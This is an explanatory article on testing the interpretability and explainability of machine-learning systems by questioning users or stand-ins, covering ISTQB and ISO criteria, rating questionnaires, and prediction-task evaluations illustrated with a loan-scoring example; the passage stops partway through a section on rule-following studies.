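# Testing whether a machine-learning system is understandable by questioning its users or people who stand in for them

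## What the test is and the terms it needs

A machine-learning system derives its rules from data, so even the people who built it often cannot explain in plain words how it reaches a result. Banks and hospitals use such systems, and both the staff who act on the results and the customers and patients affected by them need some understanding of what the system is doing. A common way to test whether they understand it is to ask them questions. When users are unavailable, the tester questions people who resemble them.

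The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) publishes syllabuses and exams for software testers. Its *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Henschelchen and colleagues, 2021) includes a table of acceptance criteria, the conditions a system has to meet before anyone signs it off. To check interpretability and explainability, the tester questions the system's users or, if they are unavailable, "people with a similar background". The criterion does not specify what to ask, how many people to ask, how similar they should be or how good their answers have to be.

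Two pages earlier, the same authors concede that the test is hard to run. Stakeholders differ in ability and may disagree, and for many types of system it is difficult even to identify the typical stakeholder. If testers run the test at all, they usually use surveys or questionnaires. The difficulty of identifying typical stakeholders is also a problem for the criterion's fallback, since a tester who cannot describe the typical user cannot pick out people of similar background.

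### What the 2026 revision changed

In April 2026, ISTQB released a rewritten *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026). Its table of acceptance criteria follows ISO/IEC 25059, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) published jointly with its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC. The standard extends the usual list of software qualities with those that matter especially for AI: functional correctness, adaptability, user controllability, transparency, robustness, intervenability (whether an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm) and the mitigation of societal and ethical risk. The syllabus table has a row for each of these and one for safety, but none for interpretability or explainability.

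Transparency is the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches its stakeholders. Both example criteria for it concern documentation. In one, the supplier provides enough information about a third-party model and the origin of its training data to satisfy a company standard. In the other, a dashboard returns the version number of the model in use and a link to its documentation. A system could meet both criteria without any user understanding it, so transparency does not replace understandability.

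The 2021 criterion is missing from the whole of the new syllabus, not only from the table, although explainability is still mentioned. The syllabus calls explainability a key challenge in its introduction. Under safety, one example criterion requires an explainability tool to map every relationship between inputs and outputs in a nuclear plant's control model, with an average accuracy of at least 99.9%. "Explainability methods" also appear on a checklist for model documentation. None of this involves asking people what they have understood. Users do give feedback in the section on drift testing, which checks whether a model has gone out of date, but that feedback is about the output, with viewers rating the films that a service recommended to them.

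The release notes mention a "consolidation" of quality characteristics but give no reason for this particular loss. One plausible reason is that most of the new example criteria include a number, such as 95% accuracy or a shutdown within half a second, and "question the users" does not. ISTQB will keep exams and courses for the older version available until 21 April 2027 in English and 21 October 2027 in other languages.

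In September 2025, ISO published another standard, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO, 2025). It deals entirely with explainability and interpretability, covering the available methods and which of them suit different stakeholders' aims at each stage of a system's life. The March 2025 draft defined explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour (ISO, 2025). The draft also has a clause on evaluating the part of the system that produces the explanations. If explainability is relative to an audience, a tester probably has to involve that audience at some point to establish it.

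### The terms, with one refused loan

Different communities discuss the same methods under different names, so ISO uses "explainability" as an umbrella term. The 2021 syllabus usefully distinguishes interpretability, which is how well a given person can understand how a system works, from explainability, which is how well that person can learn why the system produced a particular output.

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications from 0 to 100 and refuses any that score below 60. An applicant who earns €30,000 a year, already owes €12,000 and started a new job a few months ago scores 52, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant and the loan officer, who sees the score and can overrule it, are both intended users, meaning people who will use the system or be subject to its decisions in real life. The officer handles hundreds of applications and needs to know how the model behaves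 in general, including where it tends to go wrong, which is a matter of interpretability. The applicant needs to understand one refusal, and perhaps contest it, which is a matter of explainability.

An explanation is whatever the system shows about the reasons for its output, in words, numbers, pictures or examples. The bank could offer one of several kinds:

- A feature attribution says how much each part of the input counted towards the output. The average application scores 68. This applicant's debts took off 14 points and the new job took off 6, while the income added 4, which leaves 52.
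- A counterfactual explanation says what would have had to differ for the output to change. With debts of €6,000 instead of €12,000, the application would have reached 60 and the bank would have approved it.
- An example-based explanation shows similar past cases, here perhaps three earlier applicants with about the same income and debts, and what became of their applications.

Each kind of explanation leaves something out. The applicant learns from the attribution that the debts hurt most, but not how far they would have to fall to change the decision. The counterfactual provides that figure but almost nothing about the rest of the model. An officer looking at the three past cases has to guess which of their common features mattered. The choice of question can therefore favour one kind of explanation over another.

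Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the system computed. Suppose the model had marked this applicant down mainly for living in a poor postcode, but the explanation gave the debts as the main reason. The applicant could understand the explanation fully and still be wrong about why they were refused. In its draft, ISO distinguishes a rationale, which names causes that did affect the decision, from a justification, which names grounds sufficient for the decision whether or not they affected it. Debts of €12,000 might justify the refusal under the bank's lending rules without being the reason for it. Under the draft's definition, either one counts as an explanation if it is put in a form that people can understand.

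The draft also uses the term behavioural accuracy for how well the decisions an explanation leads people to expect match the system's decisions. This is weaker than faithfulness. If people in poor postcodes also tend to have large debts, an explanation based on debts will predict most refusals correctly even if postcode is the cause. A user who predicts the system's decisions well has therefore shown that the explanation is a good guide to its behaviour on the test cases, but not that the explanation is faithful, which users can rarely judge.

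A rating question asks people to judge their own understanding, satisfaction or trust, so it has no right answer. For example, the bank might ask the applicant to rate from 1 to 7 how well he or she understands the refusal. A task question has a right answer, which a person can reach only by understanding something about the system. For example, the tester might ask, "Would the model have approved the same application with debts of €5,000?" and check the answer by running the model.

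### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), the machine-learning researchers Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that their colleagues judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and what the participants do. Much of the later discussion starts from this scheme.

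In application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task. The bank's loan officers would decide on actual applications using the explanations, and the tester might count how many of the model's mistakes they caught. A shortened version of the task still counts if people with the right expertise do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help other people with the same task. The bank would compare the model's explanation with a note from an experienced colleague.

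Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simplified task. Lay people can do it, which makes the study cheaper and the pool of participants larger, and the tester can isolate a single factor such as time pressure. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking participants to pick the better of two explanations or giving them one of two prediction tasks. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the system's output, such as whether a model will approve or refuse an application. They are scored against what the model does, even when it is mistaken, so correctly predicting that it will refuse a sound applicant earns a point. In counterfactual simulation, participants predict how the output would change if the input changed in a stated way. In the variant that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, they instead say what would have to change to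 turn a refusal into an approval.

The third level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no human participants. The researcher picks a formal property to stand for interpretability, such as how few features an explanation mentions, and measures it.

There are good reasons to use this third level. Experiments with people take money, time and ethical approval, and a machine-learning group may lack the resources for them. Some methods are too immature to justify testing on people, and some experiments would be unethical to run. Once a property has a formal definition, a computer can measure and optimise it over thousands of models, which a panel of loan officers could not do. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a computation, so it makes more sense to measure it against the model than to ask people about it. For most other uses, though, Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal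 measures best suited to a class of models that somebody has already validated with people. For example, measuring the length of explanations shows which are shorter, but it takes an experiment with people to show that shorter ones are better.

The ISTQB criterion of 2021 does not quite fit this scheme. It names the intended users first, as the top level does, but answering a questionnaire about a loan model is a different activity from deciding on loans. Even when the intended users take part, the test that the syllabus describes is closer to the second level than to the top one.

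### How rarely anyone asks

Researchers who propose new explanation methods seldom test them on people. In the largest count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of research papers and preprints. Excluding reviews, they found 18,254 papers in English whose titles or abstracts mention explainable, interpretable, understandable or transparent AI. A second search narrowed these to 253 with terms that suggest human involvement, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three people scored each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that researchers had tested the method on people in 128 of the remaining 237. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the full 18,254.

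The true share is probably well above 0.7%. The second search covered only titles and abstracts, and looked for "human" or "user" shortly before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" is not on the list, so a paper whose abstract reports a "user study" and uses none of the listed phrases would have been excluded before anybody read it. The 18,254 papers also include work that doesn't need such a test. Suh and colleagues mention papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, where experts can check the finding directly. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%, but smaller reviews that they cite give higher figures. Nauta and colleagues examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five had evaluated with users. In a review of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning (training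 by trial and reward), Wells and Bednarz found 17 with no user testing, so about a third may have had some. In all of these counts, most papers had no user testing.

Of the 128 papers that did question people, 13 did not report how many took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited college students to judge tools meant for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity specialists. Many only asked participants whether the method was explainable, yes or no, or had them choose between the new explanation and one with obvious grammatical or logical errors. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, when the team presented the work at a conference, a disability studies researcher described developers who test tools for blind people on sighted people in blindfolds.

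### Where the views part

Some of those failings concern what to ask and others concern whom to ask, and the main views on the test differ on the same two questions. One view on what to ask is that rating questions are better, because people can report whether an explanation has helped them. A rival view is that such reports are unreliable and that only task questions measure understanding. The strictest view on whom to ask is that only the intended users will do, and only at their real work. A second view follows the 2021 syllabus and allows people with a similar background. The newest is that the questions should go to language models, programs that generate text and can answer in the role of a loan applicant or a loan officer. A stand-in is a person or language model questioned in place of an intended user.

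A tester can combine a view on the first matter with a view on the second, and the choice depends on three disputed points. One is whether good answers predict good decisions, since an officer who scores well on a test about the loan model may not be better at spotting its bad refusals. Another is whether stand-ins answer as the intended users would. The last is what result should count as a pass, which the 2021 criterion does not specify.

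## The case for asking people to rate their own understanding

Only the applicant can say whether the bank's explanation satisfied them. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system or process. In their view, whether a statement is an explanation depends on what the person receiving it already knows and wants to do.

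How well people feel they understand a decision also affects what they do. An applicant who finds the refusal letter incomprehensible may give up or go to another bank, even if they could have correctly answered a test question about it. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (2026), measure how transparent a product seems to its users because this affects their trust and their willingness to use it. They don't claim that a high score shows correct understanding, and they recommend testing that with knowledge questions.

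Ratings also take little effort to collect. An applicant can answer ten rating questions in a few minutes, and the bank can reuse the questions for its fraud detector by changing the name of the system. Task questions take more work, since the tester has to write new ones for every model and run the model to get the right answers. Task questions also cover only what the tester thought to ask about. An open question such as "What, if anything, was unclear?" can reveal problems that nobody at the bank had considered. For example, an applicant might reply that she couldn't tell whether "debts" included her husband's car loan.

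An explanation may satisfy people without telling them anything. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), satisfaction did not differ significantly between people who received useful explanations, empty ones or none. A rating's usefulness depends partly on the questionnaire, and psychologists have a standard procedure for building one.

### Building a questionnaire

Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (XAI means explainable AI), followed the whole procedure. They first decided to measure how far a person's entire exchange with a system, including any follow-up questions, meets that person's need for explanation. Then they took 33 statements from earlier questionnaires, wrote seven new ones about interaction, and reduced the 40 to 32, merging duplicates and rewording any that were long or leading.

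For the loan applicant, a tester might write these three:

- I understand why the bank refused my application.
- The explanation contains as much detail as I need.
- I know what I could change before I apply again.

The applicant rates each statement on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Each statement contains one idea and is as easy to disagree with as to agree with. A leading version of the first statement would be "How clearly did our detailed explanation show why the bank had to refuse your application?" This presupposes that the explanation was at least somewhat clear and that the refusal was right, so an applicant who understood nothing has no natural answer. The leading wording would raise the bank's ratings without improving anyone's understanding.

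Rating scales usually have five points. Wijekoon and colleagues cite research that found longer scales were not significantly more consistent, but Hein and colleagues chose seven points to get finer distinctions. It is harder to decide how to handle people who agree with almost anything. One remedy is to word half of the statements negatively, and *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* pairs "The system's results make sense to me" with its opposite. But negative wording causes misunderstandings. Hoffman and colleagues dropped their only reversed statement, which many respondents had found confusing, and Hein and colleagues didn't write any reversed statements.

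Next, other people check the draft. Thirteen specialists judged the relevance of Wijekoon and colleagues' 32 statements, and the researchers kept the 18 that more than three-quarters of the specialists thought relevant. Ordinary users notice different faults. Hein and colleagues tried out 21 statements on 191 people, who applied them to their washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot. The researchers dropped a statement about a product's "logic", a term some people found unclear, and one about a product's limitations, which one person pointed out makes little sense for a washing machine.

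In the pilot, Wijekoon and colleagues had 238 people judge either a chatbot that recommends university courses or a system that assesses welfare applications. Each person saw a good version of the exchange or one the researchers had deliberately made worse.

The pilot answers show whether the questionnaire is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the statements move together. For *k* statements,

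α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single statements / variance of the total scores)

Variance is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose four applicants answer the three loan questions as follows:

| | Understand why | Enough detail | Know what to change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Applicant B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
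| Applicant C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Applicant D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The variances of the individual statements add up to 5.5 and the variance of the totals is 14.5, so α = 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5) = 0.93. The totals vary more because an applicant who gives a high answer to one statement tends to give high answers to the others. If the answers were unrelated, highs and lows would partly cancel out, the totals would have a variance of about 5.5, and alpha would be about 0. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7 and far more than four respondents.

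Wijekoon and colleagues' questionnaire had an internal consistency of 0.96. Statements that merely reword each other can also produce a figure this high, but the researchers compared the statements in pairs and found none that overlapped too much. When 35 of the students answered again four weeks later, their total scores correlated with their earlier ones at 0.76, which is reasonably stable.

A questionnaire is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Validity in Psychological Tests* points out that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. If every applicant used the form to express anger at a refusal or relief at an approval, alpha would be excellent even though the scores would not measure understanding. *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* deals with a similar problem by adjusting satisfaction scores for how wrong the system's prediction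 was. The bank could at least report the scores of approved and refused applicants separately.

One test of validity is whether the scores separate good explanations from bad ones. In Wijekoon and colleagues' pilot, the good versions averaged 71 points out of 90 and the bad ones 58, a clear difference between groups. The result was much weaker for individuals, since a statistical classifier that used a person's answers to guess which version they had seen was right 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. On that evidence, a bank could use such a scale to choose between two designs for its letter, but hardly to establish that a particular applicant had received a good explanation.

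### The main instruments

Most testers can start from an existing questionnaire, such as the Explanation Satisfaction Scale of Hoffman and colleagues. Users rate their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. The first four are that they understand from the explanation how the system works, and that the explanation is satisfying, sufficiently detailed and complete. The other four are that the explanation tells them how to use the system, serves their goals, shows how accurate the system is, and lets them judge when to trust it. The scale is for people who have already worked with the system and received explanations from it. Researchers can average the eight ratings into one score.

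Its reliability is good. Hoffman and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.86, and later studies found 0.91 (the well-being study) and 0.75 (*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025)). The evidence for its validity is thinner. At a meeting sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, 35 people, most of them researchers, sorted nine draft statements into essential, useful and unnecessary. An index of their agreement averaged between 0.43 and 0.60 across professional groups, against a recommended minimum of 0.50. Then eight students and junior researchers rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones scored much higher, but with so few people the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The good explanations also averaged 42.75 points, although eight statements with five points each allow only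 40, so the volunteers may have filled in the longer draft.

Hoffman and colleagues also wrote an Explanation Goodness Checklist, with seven similar yes-or-no questions. It is for researchers who had no part in building the system, not for users, and they judge the explanation on its own, outside any real use. The bank could give it to a few outside specialists before asking any applicants. Hoffman and colleagues derived the checklist from the literature on good explanations but did not test it as they had tested the satisfaction scale. Hein and colleagues object that yes-or-no answers are too coarse for comparing designs, and that experts' verdicts can differ from users'.

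The other widely used instrument is the System Causability Scale, which Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, modelled on a ten-item usability questionnaire from 1986. By causability they mean how far an explanation gives a user causal understanding, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, in a particular context. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5:

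- The data included all the relevant known causes, in enough detail.
- They understood the explanations in the context of their work.
- They could change the level of detail.
- They needed no support to understand the explanations.
- The explanations helped them to understand causes.
- They could use the explanations with what they already knew.
- They found no inconsistencies between explanations.
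- Most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly.
- They needed no further references, such as medical guidelines.
- The explanations arrived promptly and efficiently.

The score is the sum divided by 50. In Holzinger and colleagues' only example, a doctor in Ottawa rated a standard calculator of heart disease risk, and the answers added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. A user who strongly disagreed with every statement would still score 0.20, and one who was neutral throughout would score 0.60, so the score isn't a percentage, though it looks like one. Holzinger and colleagues warn that the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may not equal the other steps, which makes any calculation with the numbers questionable.

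According to Wijekoon and colleagues, this scale has been validated only in one small medical pilot. The most recent work on it is a translation, *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (Attanasio and Mortezapour, 2025), for which 15 experts judged whether each statement was necessary. Attanasio and Mortezapour reworded three statements and removed the one about how quickly "most people" would learn, which only about half of the experts considered necessary. The removal makes sense, because users can report their own understanding but can only guess at other people's. Attanasio and Mortezapour did not test whether answers stay stable over time, nor did they compare good and bad explanations.

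Both scales fit the loan officer better than the applicant. Hoffman and colleagues ask mostly about interpretability and how to use the system, not about the reason for a single refusal. Holzinger and colleagues refer to the user's work and expect the user to know which causes are relevant. A tester can reword the statements for applicants, but then the earlier validation no longer fully applies, and the new version needs its own pilot.

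Neither scale measures how much explanation people want. Hein and colleagues therefore present every statement in two versions, one about how transparent the product seems and one about how transparent it should be. If applicants rate the bank 3 out of 7 for showing which personal data it uses but want a 6, the bank knows what to work on. A low score matters less if nobody wants that thing explained.

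### Interviews and thinking aloud

A low rating for "I understand why the bank refused my application" shows that the applicant is having trouble but doesn't identify the problem. To find it, the tester can interview the applicant, starting with open questions, such as why the applicant thinks the bank refused, and following up on the answers. The tester can also have the applicant think aloud while reading the refusal letter, and mostly keep quiet. This captures confusion closer to when it happens. The tester records and transcribes both kinds of session, and then two people independently label each passage by topic, compare their labels and group them into themes.

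Both methods can also improve the questionnaire. Attanasio and Mortezapour had five students think aloud while filling in the Italian scale and made small changes to the wording as a result. When a student hesitates over a statement or explains it wrongly, this reveals a fault in the statement that alpha would not detect.

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked ten people to think aloud while judging whether product reviews were genuine or fake. They did this before they had any explanation to test. Participants trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned drawbacks, and distrusted long ones, repeated recommendations and studio-quality photographs. Some noticed that their own rules failed, for example when a review that had seemed too plain to be paid for turned out to be fake. All ten had degrees, and several worked or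 studied in computing, so the study can show that some people reason this way but not how many shoppers do.

### Written explanations against highlighted words

Naveed and colleagues then used these findings to design explanations, and asked a larger group to compare them with a common alternative, a form of feature attribution that coloured single words in the review. ChatGPT wrote the new explanations, which gave reasons in a short list. One reason was that a reviewer had bought the same item as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

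The researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and excluded 26 who failed attention checks. The remaining 166, who stood in for online shoppers in general, were fluent in English, had shopped online before and were 39 years old on average. In each of six rounds, participants saw one review with both explanations and spent at least two minutes on it. They then answered 13 questions on a five-point scale from +2 (the written explanation is "much better") to −2 (the highlighting is "much better"), with 0 meaning no difference.

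| Quality | What participants compared | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Which satisfied them more; which met their expectations better | 1.33 |
| Understandability | Which was easier to understand; which was clearer; which made the AI's decision process more transparent | 1.31 |
| Trust | Which raised their trust in the decision; which made them believe that the AI was right | 1.22 |
| Decision support | Which helped them decide better; which made them more confident in classifying the review | 1.20 |
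| Persuasiveness | Which convinced them more; which influenced their opinion more | 1.04 |
| Mental effort | Which was more demanding; which took more effort (reversed, so that a positive score means less effort for the written explanation) | 0.83 |

All six differences were statistically significant. The calculation treats the 996 sets of answers as independent, although each person supplied six, so it makes the results look more precise than they are. Preferences this strong would very probably still be significant after correcting for this.

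The open comments were more useful for design than the mean ratings, and they raised points that none of the 13 questions covered. Several participants found the highlighting arbitrary, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". A few liked the highlighting for its speed. Others thought the written explanations were too long or repetitive, and some suggested combining the two.

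It is less clear what the ratings measured. Answers within each quality were consistent, with alphas from 0.71 to 0.88, but satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and trust and decision support at 0.96. Only mental effort was clearly distinct from the other qualities. Naveed and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every answer. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated 30 counterfactual explanations on eight scales, and most of the scales also rose and fell together. A questionnaire that asks about understanding separately may therefore only measure how much people liked the explanation.

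The comparison also favoured the written explanations in ways that the ratings could not reveal. ChatGPT was instructed to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" using the cues that the ten interviewees had mentioned, and people then rated the results as convincing and trustworthy. The highlighting came from a different model, so the two explanations described different computations, and Naveed and colleagues did not test whether either was faithful. ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so participants were always right to believe the AI, and the study cannot show whether the written explanations would have been just as convincing about a mistake. Since every question was comparative, participants could also have thought both explanations were poor.

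The study does show that shoppers much prefer written reasons to coloured words for this task, and roughly why. This is useful to a company choosing between the two designs.

### Complaints from within the field

In spring 2025, 20 specialists met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to discuss how to evaluate explanations. Stumpf, Teso and Daly edited the report of the meeting, *Explainability in Focus* (2025). In a talk titled "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?", Stumpf complained that researchers lack consistent measures that involve people. Another participant, Timo Speith, had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI (XAI), many of them overlapping or identical under different names. Speith urged researchers to be clear about whether they are measuring understanding of the explanation, of the output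 or of the model. An applicant might understand the sentence "your debts were too high" without knowing how the model weighs debts.

The group proposes keeping rating questions but adding a check on them. Researchers would measure both self-reported understanding, using agreement statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave", and observed understanding, using a prediction task, for example. Participants would also say how confident they are in each answer. The group recommends analysing each question separately, because a total score can hide a question that everybody got wrong.

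Which ratings to collect depends on the purpose. The group considers users' satisfaction less relevant when experts use explanations to repair a model than when job applicants want to know whether a hiring system treated them fairly. In a proposed intensive care study, nurses would decide which of ten patients gets the one free bed, first alone and then with the AI's ranking. In a control condition, nurses would see the ranking without an explanation. The nurses would rate their trust, their understanding and the helpfulness of the explanation only after the last decision, so that the researchers could compare those ratings with the decisions.

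The group's main reason for collecting both ratings and test scores is that the gap between them matters. A loan officer who rates her understanding at 5 but predicts the model's decisions badly may rely on the model when she shouldn't, while a colleague who rates his at 2 but predicts well may ignore good advice. The bank would need to train them differently, and neither ratings nor test scores alone would show which training each person needs.

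## The case for questions with right answers

Someone who understands a system should be able to predict what it will do. On this view, a tester should show a loan officer an application, ask whether the model will approve it, and then run the model to check her answer, rather than ask her how well she understands the model. Researchers call this predictability simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as the degree to which people correctly predict a model's outputs when they have its explanations.

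Test scores have a known baseline, which ratings lack. An officer who guesses between "approve" and "refuse" will get about half the answers right, so a score of 50% means she has shown no understanding. Nobody knows what rating an officer with no understanding would give. Politeness also can't raise a test score the way it can raise a rating.

Ratings may also fail to reflect what people can do. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had students rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why a model had classified a film review as it did. The same students then predicted the model's output for an altered review. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings were of little use for predicting who would answer correctly. Hase and Bansal note that this does not prove there is no link.

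### Four kinds of task question

| Task | The participant sees | The tester hides | The question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | A new application | The model's decision | What will the model decide? |
| Counterfactual simulation | An application, the model's decision on it, and an altered version | The decision on the altered version | What will the model decide now? |
| Spotting errors | An application and the model's decision | The correct decision | Is the model right? |
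| Choosing between explanations | Several decisions and two explanations | Which explanation belongs to the model | Which one fits? |

In the first three tasks, some participants also get an explanation, and those in the control condition do not.

Forward simulation tests can easily give away the answer. In the version that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, participants see the explanation of the case they have to predict, and many explanations reveal the model's output. The attribution for the refused loan starts at 68, subtracts 14 and 6, and adds 4. An officer can calculate the total of 52, see that it is below 60 and predict a refusal, even if she knows nothing else about the model. The tester therefore has to withhold the output and anything that reveals it.

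One solution is to explain some cases and test people on others. Hase and Bansal did this in four steps:

1. The participant studies 16 cases, with the correct answer and the model's output for each but no explanations.
2. The participant puts the examples away and predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. The participant studies the first 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
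4. The participant predicts the same new cases again.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between steps 2 and 4 to the explanations. But by step 4 the participants have also had a second look at the examples and a second try at the questions. A control group that repeats step 3 without explanations would show how much of the improvement comes from practice. Some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned, so a low score may partly reflect poor memory. To reduce this problem, a bank could let its officers keep the examples in front of them, as they could at work.

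Another solution is to explain the test case itself but leave out the answer. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed people which part of a curve a system had used to classify it, but not which class that part indicated.

In counterfactual simulation, the model's decision on the original application can stay visible, because the question is about an altered one. Suppose the tester asks whether the model would have approved the refused applicant with the same debts but five years in the job. According to the attribution, the new job lowered the score by 6 points. If a settled job only cancelled that penalty, the score would rise to 58, so the officer should predict another refusal. An officer who had instead been told that debts of €6,000 would have been low enough could only guess. She could much more easily answer a question about debts of €5,000,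 because that is below the figure in her explanation. A fair test therefore needs several kinds of alteration, since each explanation helps with some more than others.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes three bad ways to choose alterations. Changing one feature at a time does not test whether people understand how features combine. Random changes produce cases that would never occur. Large changes make the answer depend on things the explanation doesn't cover. Mayne and colleagues pick real cases from the data that differ from the original in at most two features, and a bank could do the same with past applications. Hase and Bansal had a program alter their film reviews, and one came out as the odd sentence "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". They still think such cases are worth asking about, because the model will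 produce an output for them. They also made sure that about half of the alterations left the output unchanged, so that nobody could do well by always answering "no change".

To test whether people can spot errors, the tester has to know the correct decisions. For approved loans, the bank can check who repaid. It has no such record for the applicants it refused, so it might ask several experienced underwriters to agree on the right decision. The tester should count false alarms as well as the errors that people catch, because an officer who marks every decision as wrong will catch all the errors.

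Asking people to choose the better of two explanations is a task question only if the tester knows which one is better. The online shoppers who compared written reasons with highlighted words were stating a preference. To create a right answer, the tester could take one explanation from the model that made the decisions and the other from a model with different rules. The two should be equally well written, or people may choose the one that reads better. Even then, an officer might recognise the right explanation and still be unable to predict the model's next decision.

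### Scoring the answers

The usual score is the gain from the explanation:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy in the control condition

If officers predict 70% of decisions correctly with the explanation and 60% without it, the gain is 10 percentage points. The control condition matters because people can predict many decisions from common sense. Before seeing any explanations, the students in Hase and Bansal's study correctly predicted about 71% of the outputs of a model that estimated whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Without that baseline, a tester might have credited the explanations with the whole score.

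A gain of 10 points is more impressive when there is little room for improvement. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Going from 60% to 70% gives 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, so the explanation provided a quarter of the possible improvement. Going from 90% to 95% gives 0.5. Normalised gain becomes unstable when scores in the control condition are close to perfect. If people get 19 out of 20 without the explanation, one extra correct answer moves the gain from 0 to 1.

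Under either formula, the choice of test cases can make people seem to understand a model when they don't. Suppose the model makes the right decision on 80% of applications. An experienced officer who ignores the model and always decides correctly will match it on 80% of cases, with no grasp of how it works. If the tester instead picks cases so that the model is wrong on half of them, her score falls to 50%, the same as guessing, because on a two-way choice she gives the opposite answer whenever the model is wrong.

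A second officer knows some of the model's faults. She correctly predicts its output on 90% of the cases it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong.

| | Model right on 80% of test cases | Model right on 50% of test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who always gives the right decision | 80% | 50% |
| Officer who knows some of the model's faults | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% |

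The two officers look equally good on the everyday mix of cases, and only the balanced mix shows that the second one knows something about the model. Hase and Bansal balanced their cases this way because their models were right about 81% to 83% of the time. For a bank, balancing the cases would mean using equal numbers of sound approvals, bad approvals, sound refusals and bad refusals.

A score from a test balanced between the model's errors and its correct decisions doesn't estimate how often an officer will predict the model correctly in a normal week, so it is best to report her accuracy on each group separately. Finding enough errors for a balanced test can also be hard. If a model is right 98% of the time, the tester needs about 2,500 cases with known answers to collect 50 mistakes.

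With these precautions in place, Hase and Bansal found little benefit from explanations. They tested five explanation methods on two kinds of data with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. LIME, a feature attribution method, raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 points. A method that showed similar examples raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by about 10 points. These were the only clear gains in 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance. The groups were small, so the study may have missed benefits from the other methods.

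### What makes rules slow to follow

Task questions can also show what to fix in an explanation. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured which features of a set of if-then rules slow people down. The rules described which foods an alien liked in which situations or, in a medical version, which drugs suited its symptoms. Because the alien was fictional, participants had to rely on the rules, which stayed in view throughout, rather than on prior knowledge.

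Participants answered three kinds of question. In forward simulation, they worked out what the rules would recommend. In counterfactual simulation, they said whether replacing one symptom with another would change whether a suggested drug was right. In verification, they checked a suggested drug against the rules. This resembles spotting errors, but it would only reveal decisions that break the rules, so a loan officer who checks refusals this way will not notice that a rule is bad.

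Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 367. They excluded most of the others for failing the practice questions. They varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts in them and how often the same terms came up.

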